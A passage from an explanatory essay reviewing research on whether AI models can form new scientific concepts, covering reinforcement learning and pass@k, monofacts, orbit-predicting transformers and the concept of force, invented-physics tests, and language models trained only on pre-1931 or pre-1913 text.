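The model uses no new concept, because it only plays moves that many of the chess players it learned from would have chosen anyway. Voting also fails where most players make the same mistake, since it makes that mistake more certain. *Transcendence* reports that a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and attributes this to a lack of variety in their play. New concepts often start as minority views, and a vote among the physicists of 1690 might well have rejected universal gravitation, as Huygens did.

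A model that outperforms every person in its training data may still use only their concepts, because it can do better by averaging out their individual errors. This averaging is evidence against the idea that imitation limits a model to the level of the people it imitates.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or sharpens them

Reinforcement learning might give language models new abilities, or it might make them more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these happens in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

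Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 20% of its attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model four times as successful on a single attempt, but with many attempts it now solves fewer problems.

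Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and problems that include images. On competition mathematics problems left out of training, 450 steps of reinforcement learning raised the share that one model solved in a single attempt from 10.2% to 28.3%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23 that the starting model solved. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had also solved 19 of them.

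One proposed explanation for the difference from Go is the number of options. A Go program can learn from random moves because it has at most a few hundred to choose from and every game has a winner. Random text is almost never a correct proof, so a language model needs pretraining before it can produce anything worth rewarding. But pretraining then determines what the model tries. Attempts that differ greatly from what it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense, and training discourages them.

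There is also an arithmetical reason, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe. In a widely used training method called GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method compares each attempt's reward *r* with the group's average *r̄*, and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards, *σ*:

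advantage = (*r* − *r̄*)/*σ*.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training moves the model towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A small constant in the formula prevents division by zero.) If solving the problem takes an idea the model never tries, more attempts of the same kind won't help. This is a much more concrete mechanism for an abstraction barrier than the one Genewein and colleagues offer.

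The evidence that training fails to widen the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that training narrows it. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms using pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. On an easier set of mathematics problems, all six trained models scored slightly above the starting model's 96.2%. The more consistent result is that pass@256 hardly changed while pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt, more than doubled.

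The starting model may also have solved some problems by luck, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest problems by hand and found at least one valid solution to most of them. But one of the two example solutions they print contains two errors that cancel out. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

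### Later experiments on the same dispute

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, these problems are easy, and the study also found that a further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

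*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a starting model with its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The trained model's pass@1 was 19.3%, against 10.0% for the starting model. In one test, the starting model wrote each answer, but the researchers used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the starting model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain, and that part is unlikely to consist of new concepts because it comes from one ordinary word.

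But the same experiments show that "sharpening" is a misleading name for what training does. Zhang and colleagues also tried literal sharpening, which makes a model's likely answers even likelier, as a low temperature does in chess. It did not consistently improve results on the AIME problems. Voting favours answers that are already common, whereas reinforcement learning favours answers the verifier accepts, even if the model rarely produced them before. So the verifier does add information, though perhaps only about which of the model's existing habits to rely on.

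Other researchers argue that the early experiments were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. They reported that it solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. It improved most where the starting model was weakest. But on some mathematics tasks it could solve a narrower range of problems than the starting model, as Yue and colleagues had found. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training of a model of the same size produced gains ranging from 13.9% in coding to 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains in typical performance don't by themselves show that the model can solve new kinds of problem. Together, though, the two papers suggest that reinforcement learning can add abilities where pretraining left the model weak, provided some attempts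 succeed.

Cai and colleagues found a way to widen the range of problems a model can solve that takes fewer resources. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about twenty problems that it had failed, or nearly failed, in 256 attempts. Across five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore does not fix the range of problems a model can solve. But the new ways of reasoning came from a teacher that already had them, as when adults teach a child to count.

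Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts a model can take and still count as "already able" to solve a problem. Given enough attempts, random typing would produce every proof ever written, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Fodor and Carey disagree over the same gap between what a learner can express and what it can find. The gap matters most for long tasks. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the starting model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in ten trillion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete them 35% of the time. The starting model could sometimes do each step, but had practically no chance of completing the whole solution. Reinforcement learning could therefore take a model well beyond its starting point just by recombining what it can already do, which may be part of how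 AI systems came to prove open problems in 2026.

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters. Leading developers now train far larger models with much more reinforcement learning, so the results may not hold for those models.

### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) propose in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data, help a model to produce something new.

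In 2024, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate to language models. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species recorded only once, the rule estimates a 12 in 100 chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Many one-off sightings suggest that many species remain unseen. Similarly, a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, has to give unseen statements about as much probability as the share of monofacts, or facts that appear only once, in its training data. Kalai and Vempala assumed that nearly all unseen statements are false, and concluded that such models must hallucinate when trained on many monofacts.

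Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that a discovery is also an unseen statement, one that happens to be true. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between *α* and *β*. Leaving out terms for poor calibration and sampling error, the expected share of a model's output that consists of discoveries lies between

*α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* and *βμ*.

Here *μ* is the share of monofacts, and *ρ* is the fraction of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. For example, if *μ* is 20%, *ρ* is 50%, and the candidates have between a 10% and a 30% chance of being true, then between 1% and 6% of the output will be discoveries. The model will also produce hallucinations, and if each candidate has a 10% chance of being true, there will be nine falsehoods on the frontier for every discovery.

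To test this, the researchers trained two openly available models on equal-sized sets of known materials. The share of monofacts in each set ranged from none to 100%. A monofact here is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs only once in the set. The models then had to give the exact formulas of materials added to a public database after the models' original training data ended. For each material, they received its elements, some of its properties and its crystal structure with the elements' identities removed. With 16 attempts per material, one model's success rate was 21.3% after training on a set with no monofacts, 22.5% with half monofacts and 27.8% with only monofacts.

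The trend also appeared in a second task, predicting changes to DNA sequences. It persisted when every training set contained the same number of different element combinations, so variety alone doesn't explain it. But it disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data three or five times, which made the model less well calibrated. Training on DNA alone did not help with materials.

On new examples similar to the training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as the theory predicts. On the materials added later, nearly all of the model's proposals were absent from its training set, and more monofacts made a larger share of them correct.

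This experiment uses "discovery" in a narrow sense, which limits its bearing on the debate about concepts. The prompt supplies the elements and the model only has to find their proportions, so every success is a recombination. The model also succeeded more than a fifth of the time without any monofacts. Still, the results give a practical reason to keep rare items in training data. If the pattern also holds in pretraining, which Uzunoglu and colleagues leave to future work, developers who remove one-off facts to cut hallucinations may also reduce the model's capacity for discovery.

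### Rules and a perfect verifier

Games are still the clearest cases of models going beyond human data, but the learner there has advantages that a scientist lacks. AlphaZero's designers gave it the exact rules, so it could play out millions of games, all of them legal chess. A later program, MuZero, had to learn how its moves would change the game. But it practised in a simulator that already enforced the rules, and it could start again as often as necessary, whereas scientists have no simulator that contains undiscovered physics.

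The learner also had a perfect verifier, since the rules determine who has won. This removes the difficulty that Cao and Yang describe. A program with a useful new chess concept will win more games, so training will preserve the concept even if no person recognises it. Training also kept the extra predictions in Oh and colleagues' agents because they led to higher scores. Johannsen's "gene" had no score of this kind. Silver and Sutton would use real-world measurements instead, but someone has to choose those measurements.

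A proof checker is close to a perfect verifier for mathematics. In physics, the learner would have to work out the rules from observations and could check them only against more observations.

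## Whether AI can find physical concepts in raw observations

Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without Newton's concept of force. Newton's theory predicts nearly the same orbits, but its concepts also apply to cannonballs, pendulums and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's concept of force.

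The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the position of every body at regular intervals. They turned these positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving every bin its own token. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards, and it learned from 20 billion tokens.

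The network made very accurate predictions for solar systems that were not in its training data. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

### Teaching the network something new

To find out what these predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues used a test they call an inductive bias probe. A few examples always fit more than one rule, so a learner has to rely on assumptions to choose between them. The way it generalises from a small dataset therefore reveals those assumptions.

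In Newton's mechanics, the state of a planet and its sun consists of their masses, relative position and relative velocity. Two planets can reach the same state by different routes, and from then on they move identically. A learner that has picked up this idea should treat the two alike on any new task. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 points from simulated orbits with numbers calculated from their states. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for very similar ones.

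The researchers also trained the network to output the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they trained it to output the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. Newton's formula is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them, but the search found a different formula for each sample. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. When a simple method given the true state made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

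Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but that probably reads too much into the formulas. According to the paper's appendix, the samples are random draws from one test set, and all the predictions came from the same trained network. That network computes a single function, so the five formulas are five bad approximations to it. They are good evidence that the function isn't Newton's law, but not that the network switches between laws.

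An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that such a network instead learns what it needs to make its predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move, then trained them further to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, yet it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models had kept enough information about the board to predict moves, which is what they were first trained to do. This fits Nayebi's warning that an agent need not draw distinctions that its goals do not require. A network that only has to continue orbits can do so without using the concept of force, as Kepler did.

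In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly included text about Newton. They gave the models a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the remaining force values. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the Sun but not that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, so a model can learn a concept from textbooks and still fail to use it where it applies. But these models date from 2025, and the experiment covered only five solar systems.

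### From Kepler to Newton by changing the set-up

Two papers from February 2026 challenge the conclusion about the orbit network in different ways. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for features of the training set-up that had prevented the network from finding force, and changed three of them.

Each bin's token begins training with random internal numbers, so the network has to learn the layout of space from the data, including that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this layout only roughly. A weighted sum of a token's internal numbers accounted for about 86% of the variation in the true coordinate. A network with such imprecise coordinates will struggle to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square.

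More bins make the problem worse. In experiments on a simpler kind of oscillation, the unexplained share of the variation followed the rule

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins therefore makes the map's error about 2.5 times larger, while doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network ordinary continuous coordinates.

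With continuous coordinates, however, small errors built up from step to step until the simulated planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

Even so, the network represented orbits much as Kepler had. When it could use the last 100 positions, its internal numbers encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues restricted it to the last two positions, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

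A little mechanics explains why two positions make such a difference. If no force acted on a planet, it would repeat its last step exactly. Gravity changes this by an amount that depends on the acceleration **a**, so that for a short time interval Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + **a**(Δ*t*)².

The first two terms are simple arithmetic on the inputs. To predict well, the network has to compute the last term, which in these simulations amounts to computing the force. It also can't fit an ellipse directly from only two points.

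The network therefore found force largely because of the restriction, which Liu and colleagues chose because they knew that Newton's law has this form. Bundy would say that they built the space in which the network found it. In their defence, "the near future depends on the recent past" is a much more general assumption than an inverse-square law, and a scientist could reasonably try it without knowing the answer. But the networks with longer memories predicted orbits better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A developer who tried several memory lengths and kept the most accurate network would have discarded the Newtonian network and kept a Keplerian one.

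### Reading a concept without retraining

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original network contained much information about force, and that the test destroyed this information. Vafa and colleagues had tested the network by training it further, which changes its internal numbers. Internò and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged. They estimated the force from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, and trained only the weights in that sum.

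Across 50 test sets with conditions outside the original training range, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. When they retrained the whole network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05. The retraining data included only one value for the star's mass, and the network lost much of its information about speed and distance but kept its information about mass. A weighted sum of the raw positions had a correlation of only 0.45, so the original network had done part of the force calculation.

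Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. In a simulation of a supernova, none of the networks learned to predict the explosion well, and reading their internal numbers before retraining revealed almost nothing about the explosion's energy. Retraining a whole network raised the correlation with energy to 0.71, but only because the network learned about energy during the test.

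This is a serious problem for the original probe, but it doesn't show that the network had Newton's concept. A correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained, and the estimates were off by 24.5% on average. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from these estimates contained a 1/*r*² term and a leftover term involving mass and distance, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses together. They also needed the true forces to train the readout, so they already knew what to look for. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that a quantity may be readable from a network even if the network doesn't use it. A physicist could approximately recover force from the information in the orbit network, but there is little sign that the network could apply this information to a new task.

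No separate study from July 2026 seems to have repeated the negative result, although recent press coverage can give that impression. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make discoveries like Einstein's, describes an orbit study by Mullainathan and colleagues from "July this year". The date is probably a mistake, because the details match the July 2025 paper. Sendhil Mullainathan is the senior author of that paper, and the team presented it in Vancouver, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*

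*AI离“理解万物”还有多远？* (衡宇, 2026) reports that JEPA-Anything, a system that appeared in September 2026, recovered Kepler's third law after training on simulated positions and velocities of planets. The law makes the frequency of an orbit proportional to its size raised to the power −1.5, and the researchers extracted a power of −1.4991 from the network's predictions. However, any network that predicts orbits accurately has to reproduce this relationship, whether or not it represents force. The same method's results on cancer may be more interesting, because they suggest that a learned quantity can be useful before anyone has a settled name for it. Researchers proposed a combined treatment based on internal factors that a model had learned, then tested it in cells, miniature tumours grown from patients' tissue, and mice.

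### Systems built to form concepts

Other researchers have designed systems specifically to find laws or concepts, usually with much more help. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022) describes how researchers spent decades getting such programs to rediscover textbook laws from clean data, arranged to make the patterns obvious. By 2022, some programs could find unknown relationships in real data, for example about how dark matter clusters.

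The help that designers give can be subtle. Freethink's *A neural network discovered Copernicus’ heliocentricity on its own* describes SciNet, which received measurements of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and arrived at a description centred on the Sun. Its designers had limited it to a few internal variables and required these to change by a fixed amount at each step. Angles measured from the Sun change almost evenly if the orbits are nearly circular, while the angle of Mars seen from Earth sometimes reverses direction. The requirement therefore strongly favoured the Sun-centred description, although nobody had told the network about it.

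AI-Newton, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2025, goes further than the orbit network, which produced no definition that anyone could inspect or reuse. AI-Newton writes down its definitions and uses them again. It works through simulated experiments with objects such as balls and springs, looks for quantities that stay constant or behave simply, and names them. For example, it can define a ball's mass by how far the ball stretches a particular spring, then use that number in other experiments. In this way it rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from noisy data. However, its language already had a way to define a fixed property of an object through an experiment, so the program didn't have to discover that objects have such properties, only which ones were worth defining.

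DreamCoder, the program that adds recurring expressions to its own library, was also tested on textbook physics formulas, presented through numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and basic list operations, built up vector operations, and then used these to form a general inverse-square pattern that fits both gravity and electric attraction. A related program called Stitch does only the library-building step. It takes a large collection of existing programs and finds functions that would make them shorter.

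| | Variables supplied | Language supplied | Tasks supplied | Scoring supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Newton | Basic measurements, such as position and time | A formal language for concepts and laws | Simulated mechanics experiments | Fit to the data, with a preference for simple laws |
| DreamCoder | The inputs and outputs of each task | A small starting set of operations | A fixed set of problems | Whether programs work, and how short they and the library are |
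| Stitch | Whatever the existing programs use | The language of those programs | A collection of finished programs | How much a new function shortens the collection |

All three systems produce explicit concepts that they or other programs can reuse, which no one has shown the orbit network does. But in each case people had already chosen the variables, so the systems didn't have to work out what to measure. This doesn't disqualify the results, because Newton also started with positions and times.

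Cao and Yang propose a test that includes this earlier stage. They imagine showing a model that has never encountered mathematics scenes of five apples, seven chairs and three people, and ask whether it would form the concept of number and keep it for later use. They write that no current system does this. The children Carey describes don't quite do it either, since adults teach them to count.

### Physics in invented worlds

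Leading language models are trained on too much physics for anyone to test whether they could discover the concept of force. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, therefore tested them on unfamiliar laws. In one invented world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Another, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. A third follows Aristotle's mechanics, which the models' training data mostly describes as mistaken.

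The test has four stages, each in a fresh session that receives only the model's written answers from earlier stages:

1. **Induction.** The model reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language, without modern physics terms, and proposes rules that explain them.
2. **Formulation.** It rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, with definitions, limits and special cases.
3. **Prediction.** It uses the rules to make numerical predictions about new situations.
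4. **Review.** It looks back over its answers and identifies any step that contains an error.

Two language models judged each answer, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed too much. To pass, a run had to succeed at the first three stages. In the first and third worlds, it also had to pass a check on the structure of its theory. Zhang reported the review stage separately.

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's world, and none of 15 in Decay World. Requiring success at every stage lowers these figures, so the models may have done better on the individual stages. If the three stages were independent and a model passed each one 74% of the time, it would pass all three only about 40% of the time, or 6 runs in 15. This explains the Decay World result less well, because runs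 there didn't have to pass the check on structure.

In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they went back to the equations of ordinary physics. The simplest of the three worlds, where force equals mass times velocity, shows how this can happen. An object under a constant force there moves at a constant speed, so it travels twice as far in twice the time. In our physics, it accelerates from rest and travels four times as far. A model that uses the ordinary formula will still correctly say that the object travels farther.

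This is some of the most direct evidence that training ties models to human concepts. The tie looks more like a strong tendency than a fixed limit, since the models sometimes completed the whole process under foreign laws. Models did far better on Shi and colleagues' puzzles, which stated the rules, whereas Zhang's models had to infer the laws and then keep to them over several steps. Zhang's models were also poor at noticing when they had failed. In every world, at least two-thirds of the reviews of work that contained an error reported no errors.

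These pass rates may not be a stable measure of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since the test. Grading is also difficult, and Zhang found that a language model that graded reliably in one world might not do so in another. Even scores on ordinary physics tests can be misleading. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found only 12 real physics errors by the models. After they fixed flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. However, Zhang's procedure includes human checks, and going back to familiar equations is a specific error that an auditor can confirm.

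Zhang's test also starts at a later stage of discovery than the orbit study. Someone has already described the invented world in words such as "push" and "heavy", so the model has to find new relations between things it already has words for.

### When a predictor needs the concept

A system that only predicts orbits hardly needs the concept of force, and Liu and colleagues' more Kepler-like networks predicted orbits better. The concept matters when the task changes. If a star suddenly lost half its mass, a network that continues an ellipse from the last 100 positions would keep predicting the old orbit. A network that calculates the force at each moment could predict the new path if it could also work out the new mass. Liu and colleagues expect a difference of this kind, but they call it speculation and did not test it.

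Vafa and colleagues gave their models new Othello tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces. Models whose assumptions better matched the true board tended to do better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and the measure. The comparison covers only a few types of network, but it suggests that lacking the concept hurts a model's performance.

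Cao and Yang's test for a useful primitive helps explain why the orbit network was unlikely to form one. The network had only one task in which a primitive could be useful enough to justify adding it, whereas Newton had many. According to 张, Mullainathan now wants researchers to judge AI systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as the accuracy of their predictions.

A natural next experiment would train one network on orbits, pendulums, springs and projectiles together, without limiting its memory to two positions, and then test it on a new kind of mechanical system. If it learned the new system from far fewer examples than networks trained on each type of motion alone, it would probably have found something that plays the same role as force. The simulated worlds that Zahavy wants for training AI could provide this variety on a much larger scale.

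## Whether models trained on old texts can reach later discoveries

Zhang invented new physical laws because current models have read so much about the real ones. Researchers can also use the real laws and train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call such models "vintage" language models in *Introducing talkie* and credit the phrase to Owain Evans. The 1680 model would be one. The test is whether a vintage model can reach a later concept without having seen it.

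张 reports that at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested testing whether a model trained on what people knew up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

A cutoff at that date would leave a major step toward general relativity in the training texts. Einstein had his thought about the falling man in 1907 and soon published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A model that had read these papers would start after the step that Zahavy regards as the jump. It would still have to describe gravity as curved spacetime and find the equations, but that is closer to the part Zahavy thinks a machine could do. A test of the jump itself would need a cutoff before the end of 1907.

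A fuller protocol, which its proposers call the Einstein test, can use any historical breakthrough:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough and gathers what people knew before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testing team describes the puzzles that scientists of the time faced, taking care not to point out clues that look important only in hindsight.
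4. The system can ask for experiments. Experts supply the results if people could have run the experiment at the time. Otherwise the system can propose another approach, and the experts have it carried out.
5. The run ends when the system says it has finished, insists on a wrong answer, or gives up. To pass, it needs a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

The fourth step addresses the objection that a model with only texts to work from has no instruments. The fifth is so strict that Einstein himself would have failed it, because he spent much of the time from 1913 to 1915 defending the wrong equations.

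In a forward-looking version of the same protocol, the system gets everything known today and has to make a new breakthrough in a chosen field. This is closer to what people want to know about superintelligence, but it would take far longer to run and judge. All attempts so far have tested whether models can reach past discoveries, and they are much simpler than the protocol.

### A model from 1900

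Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described to it some of the observations that Planck and Einstein had faced, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity.

One of these was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint ultraviolet light can do this where bright red light cannot. In 1905 Einstein explained it by supposing that light comes in separate quanta, each with energy *hν*. An electron that needs energy *W* to escape leaves with at most *hν* − *W*. If *hν* is smaller than *W*, the electron does not leave, however bright the light.

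According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. This is quite close to Einstein, who also described his quanta as independent of one another. But the answer doesn't connect a pulse's energy to the light's frequency, which is what explains the effect. The model may also have picked up the idea from its training text. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a long succession of independent pulses in the ether. His pulses were ordinary waves, not quanta. If Hla's corpus included Stokes's lecture or a summary of it, the model may have applied his idea about X-rays to visible light.

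Most of the answers failed. 张 describes a model that could produce plausible language about physics but usually imitated the phrasing of historical texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

Hla's prompts for general relativity included the elevator thought experiment, so they gave the model most of what Zahavy regards as the jump. A model that replied that gravity and acceleration are locally the same would only have been drawing the conclusion of Einstein's thought experiment.

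Modern ideas may also have reached the model through its further training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who tested Hla's model under the name GPT-1900 in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that it learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models were trained on texts that cover relativity and quanta, so their answers may explain things in a modern way even if they never mention either.

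Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, a companion model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens, with a cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers. It has a better chance of reaching special relativity because its training text covers Lorentz's theory of electrons and Planck's early work. Since the model would already have Lorentz's equation for "local time", a judge would have to look for a new interpretation of it.

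### Python for a model from 1930

Talkie, which Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, is larger, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose this cutoff because United States copyright no longer protects works published before then. For comparison, they also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation.

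Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to program, since digital computers did not exist in 1930. They showed the models a few short programs in Python, then gave them problems from a standard coding test and counted how many each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily with size.

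All the correct answers were one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to an example. In one case the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies an example with small changes will sometimes make the right change, especially with 100 attempts. Such ciphers and the idea of undoing an operation were also very old by 1930. The experiment shows that a model can write a few simple programs in a programming language absent from its training data, but the solutions contain no new concept.

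### Later knowledge in old books

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of his New Deal laws. 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Such leakage matters for the Einstein test because a single overlooked passage could contain the discovery.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes how later text gets into the training data. A 1960 edition of a 1925 book may have a new preface, editors add footnotes long after a work first appeared, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Talkie's developers trained a classifier to catch such material, but facts about the Second World War and the United Nations still got through.

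Later training can let more modern knowledge into a model trained on old texts. Talkie's developers used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias to teach its chat version to answer questions, and these sources seem safe enough. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* reports that they then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge. A judge trained on modern text can reward answers for sounding right to a modern reader.

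Telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 would cost much less than training one on old texts. But Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. For example, a model told to forget relativity would still contain information about which puzzles turned out to matter.

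Luo and colleagues made the most careful attempt to measure leakage. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They trained it on 54 billion tokens, in about two and a half passes through the collection. To avoid the problem with modern answers, they built every answer used in later training from a passage written before 1913. An answer could use only words from its passage and a short list of others, such as "the" and "this".

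They then collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each one surprised the model. If the model gives a description of *n* bytes the probability *p*, its surprise is

−log₂(*p*)/*n* bits per byte.

For example, a 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁹⁰ scores 0.9. Vintage models' scores began to rise around their cutoff dates and were higher afterwards, while a modern model's scores stayed roughly flat. So the cutoffs mostly hold, but an average over many events can hide a few leaks of later text into the training data.

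Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. An answer met the strict standard if it gave the right year and some correct information that was not in the question. The looser standard did not require the right year.

| Model (chat version) | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, loose | Later events, strict | Later events, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
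| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The low scores for later events may understate how many leaked into the training text, because these models also fail to recall most earlier events. By the looser standard, TypewriterLM recalled only about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its score of 0.6% means that its training text covered about 3% of the later ones. The true share could be higher, because an event mentioned in one footnote is harder to recall than one described in hundreds of books. A larger model trained on the same text would probably recall more of the leaked events.

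Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a fault in the catalogue data. The recorded date for a journal or other series can be the year it began, so later volumes of any series founded before 1913 could pass the filter. This fault is especially serious for a test about physics, because physicists publish in long-running journals. For example, *Nature* first appeared in 1869 and devoted an issue to relativity in 1921, which a filter with this fault could date to 1869.

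### Historical episodes in disguise

Researchers can also describe a historical episode to a model without identifying it. An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that tested whether a model could tell which of two rival explanations reinterprets the existing description. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories illustrate the difference. They agreed on the measurements of the time, but Einstein's did without Lorentz's ether, which nobody could detect.

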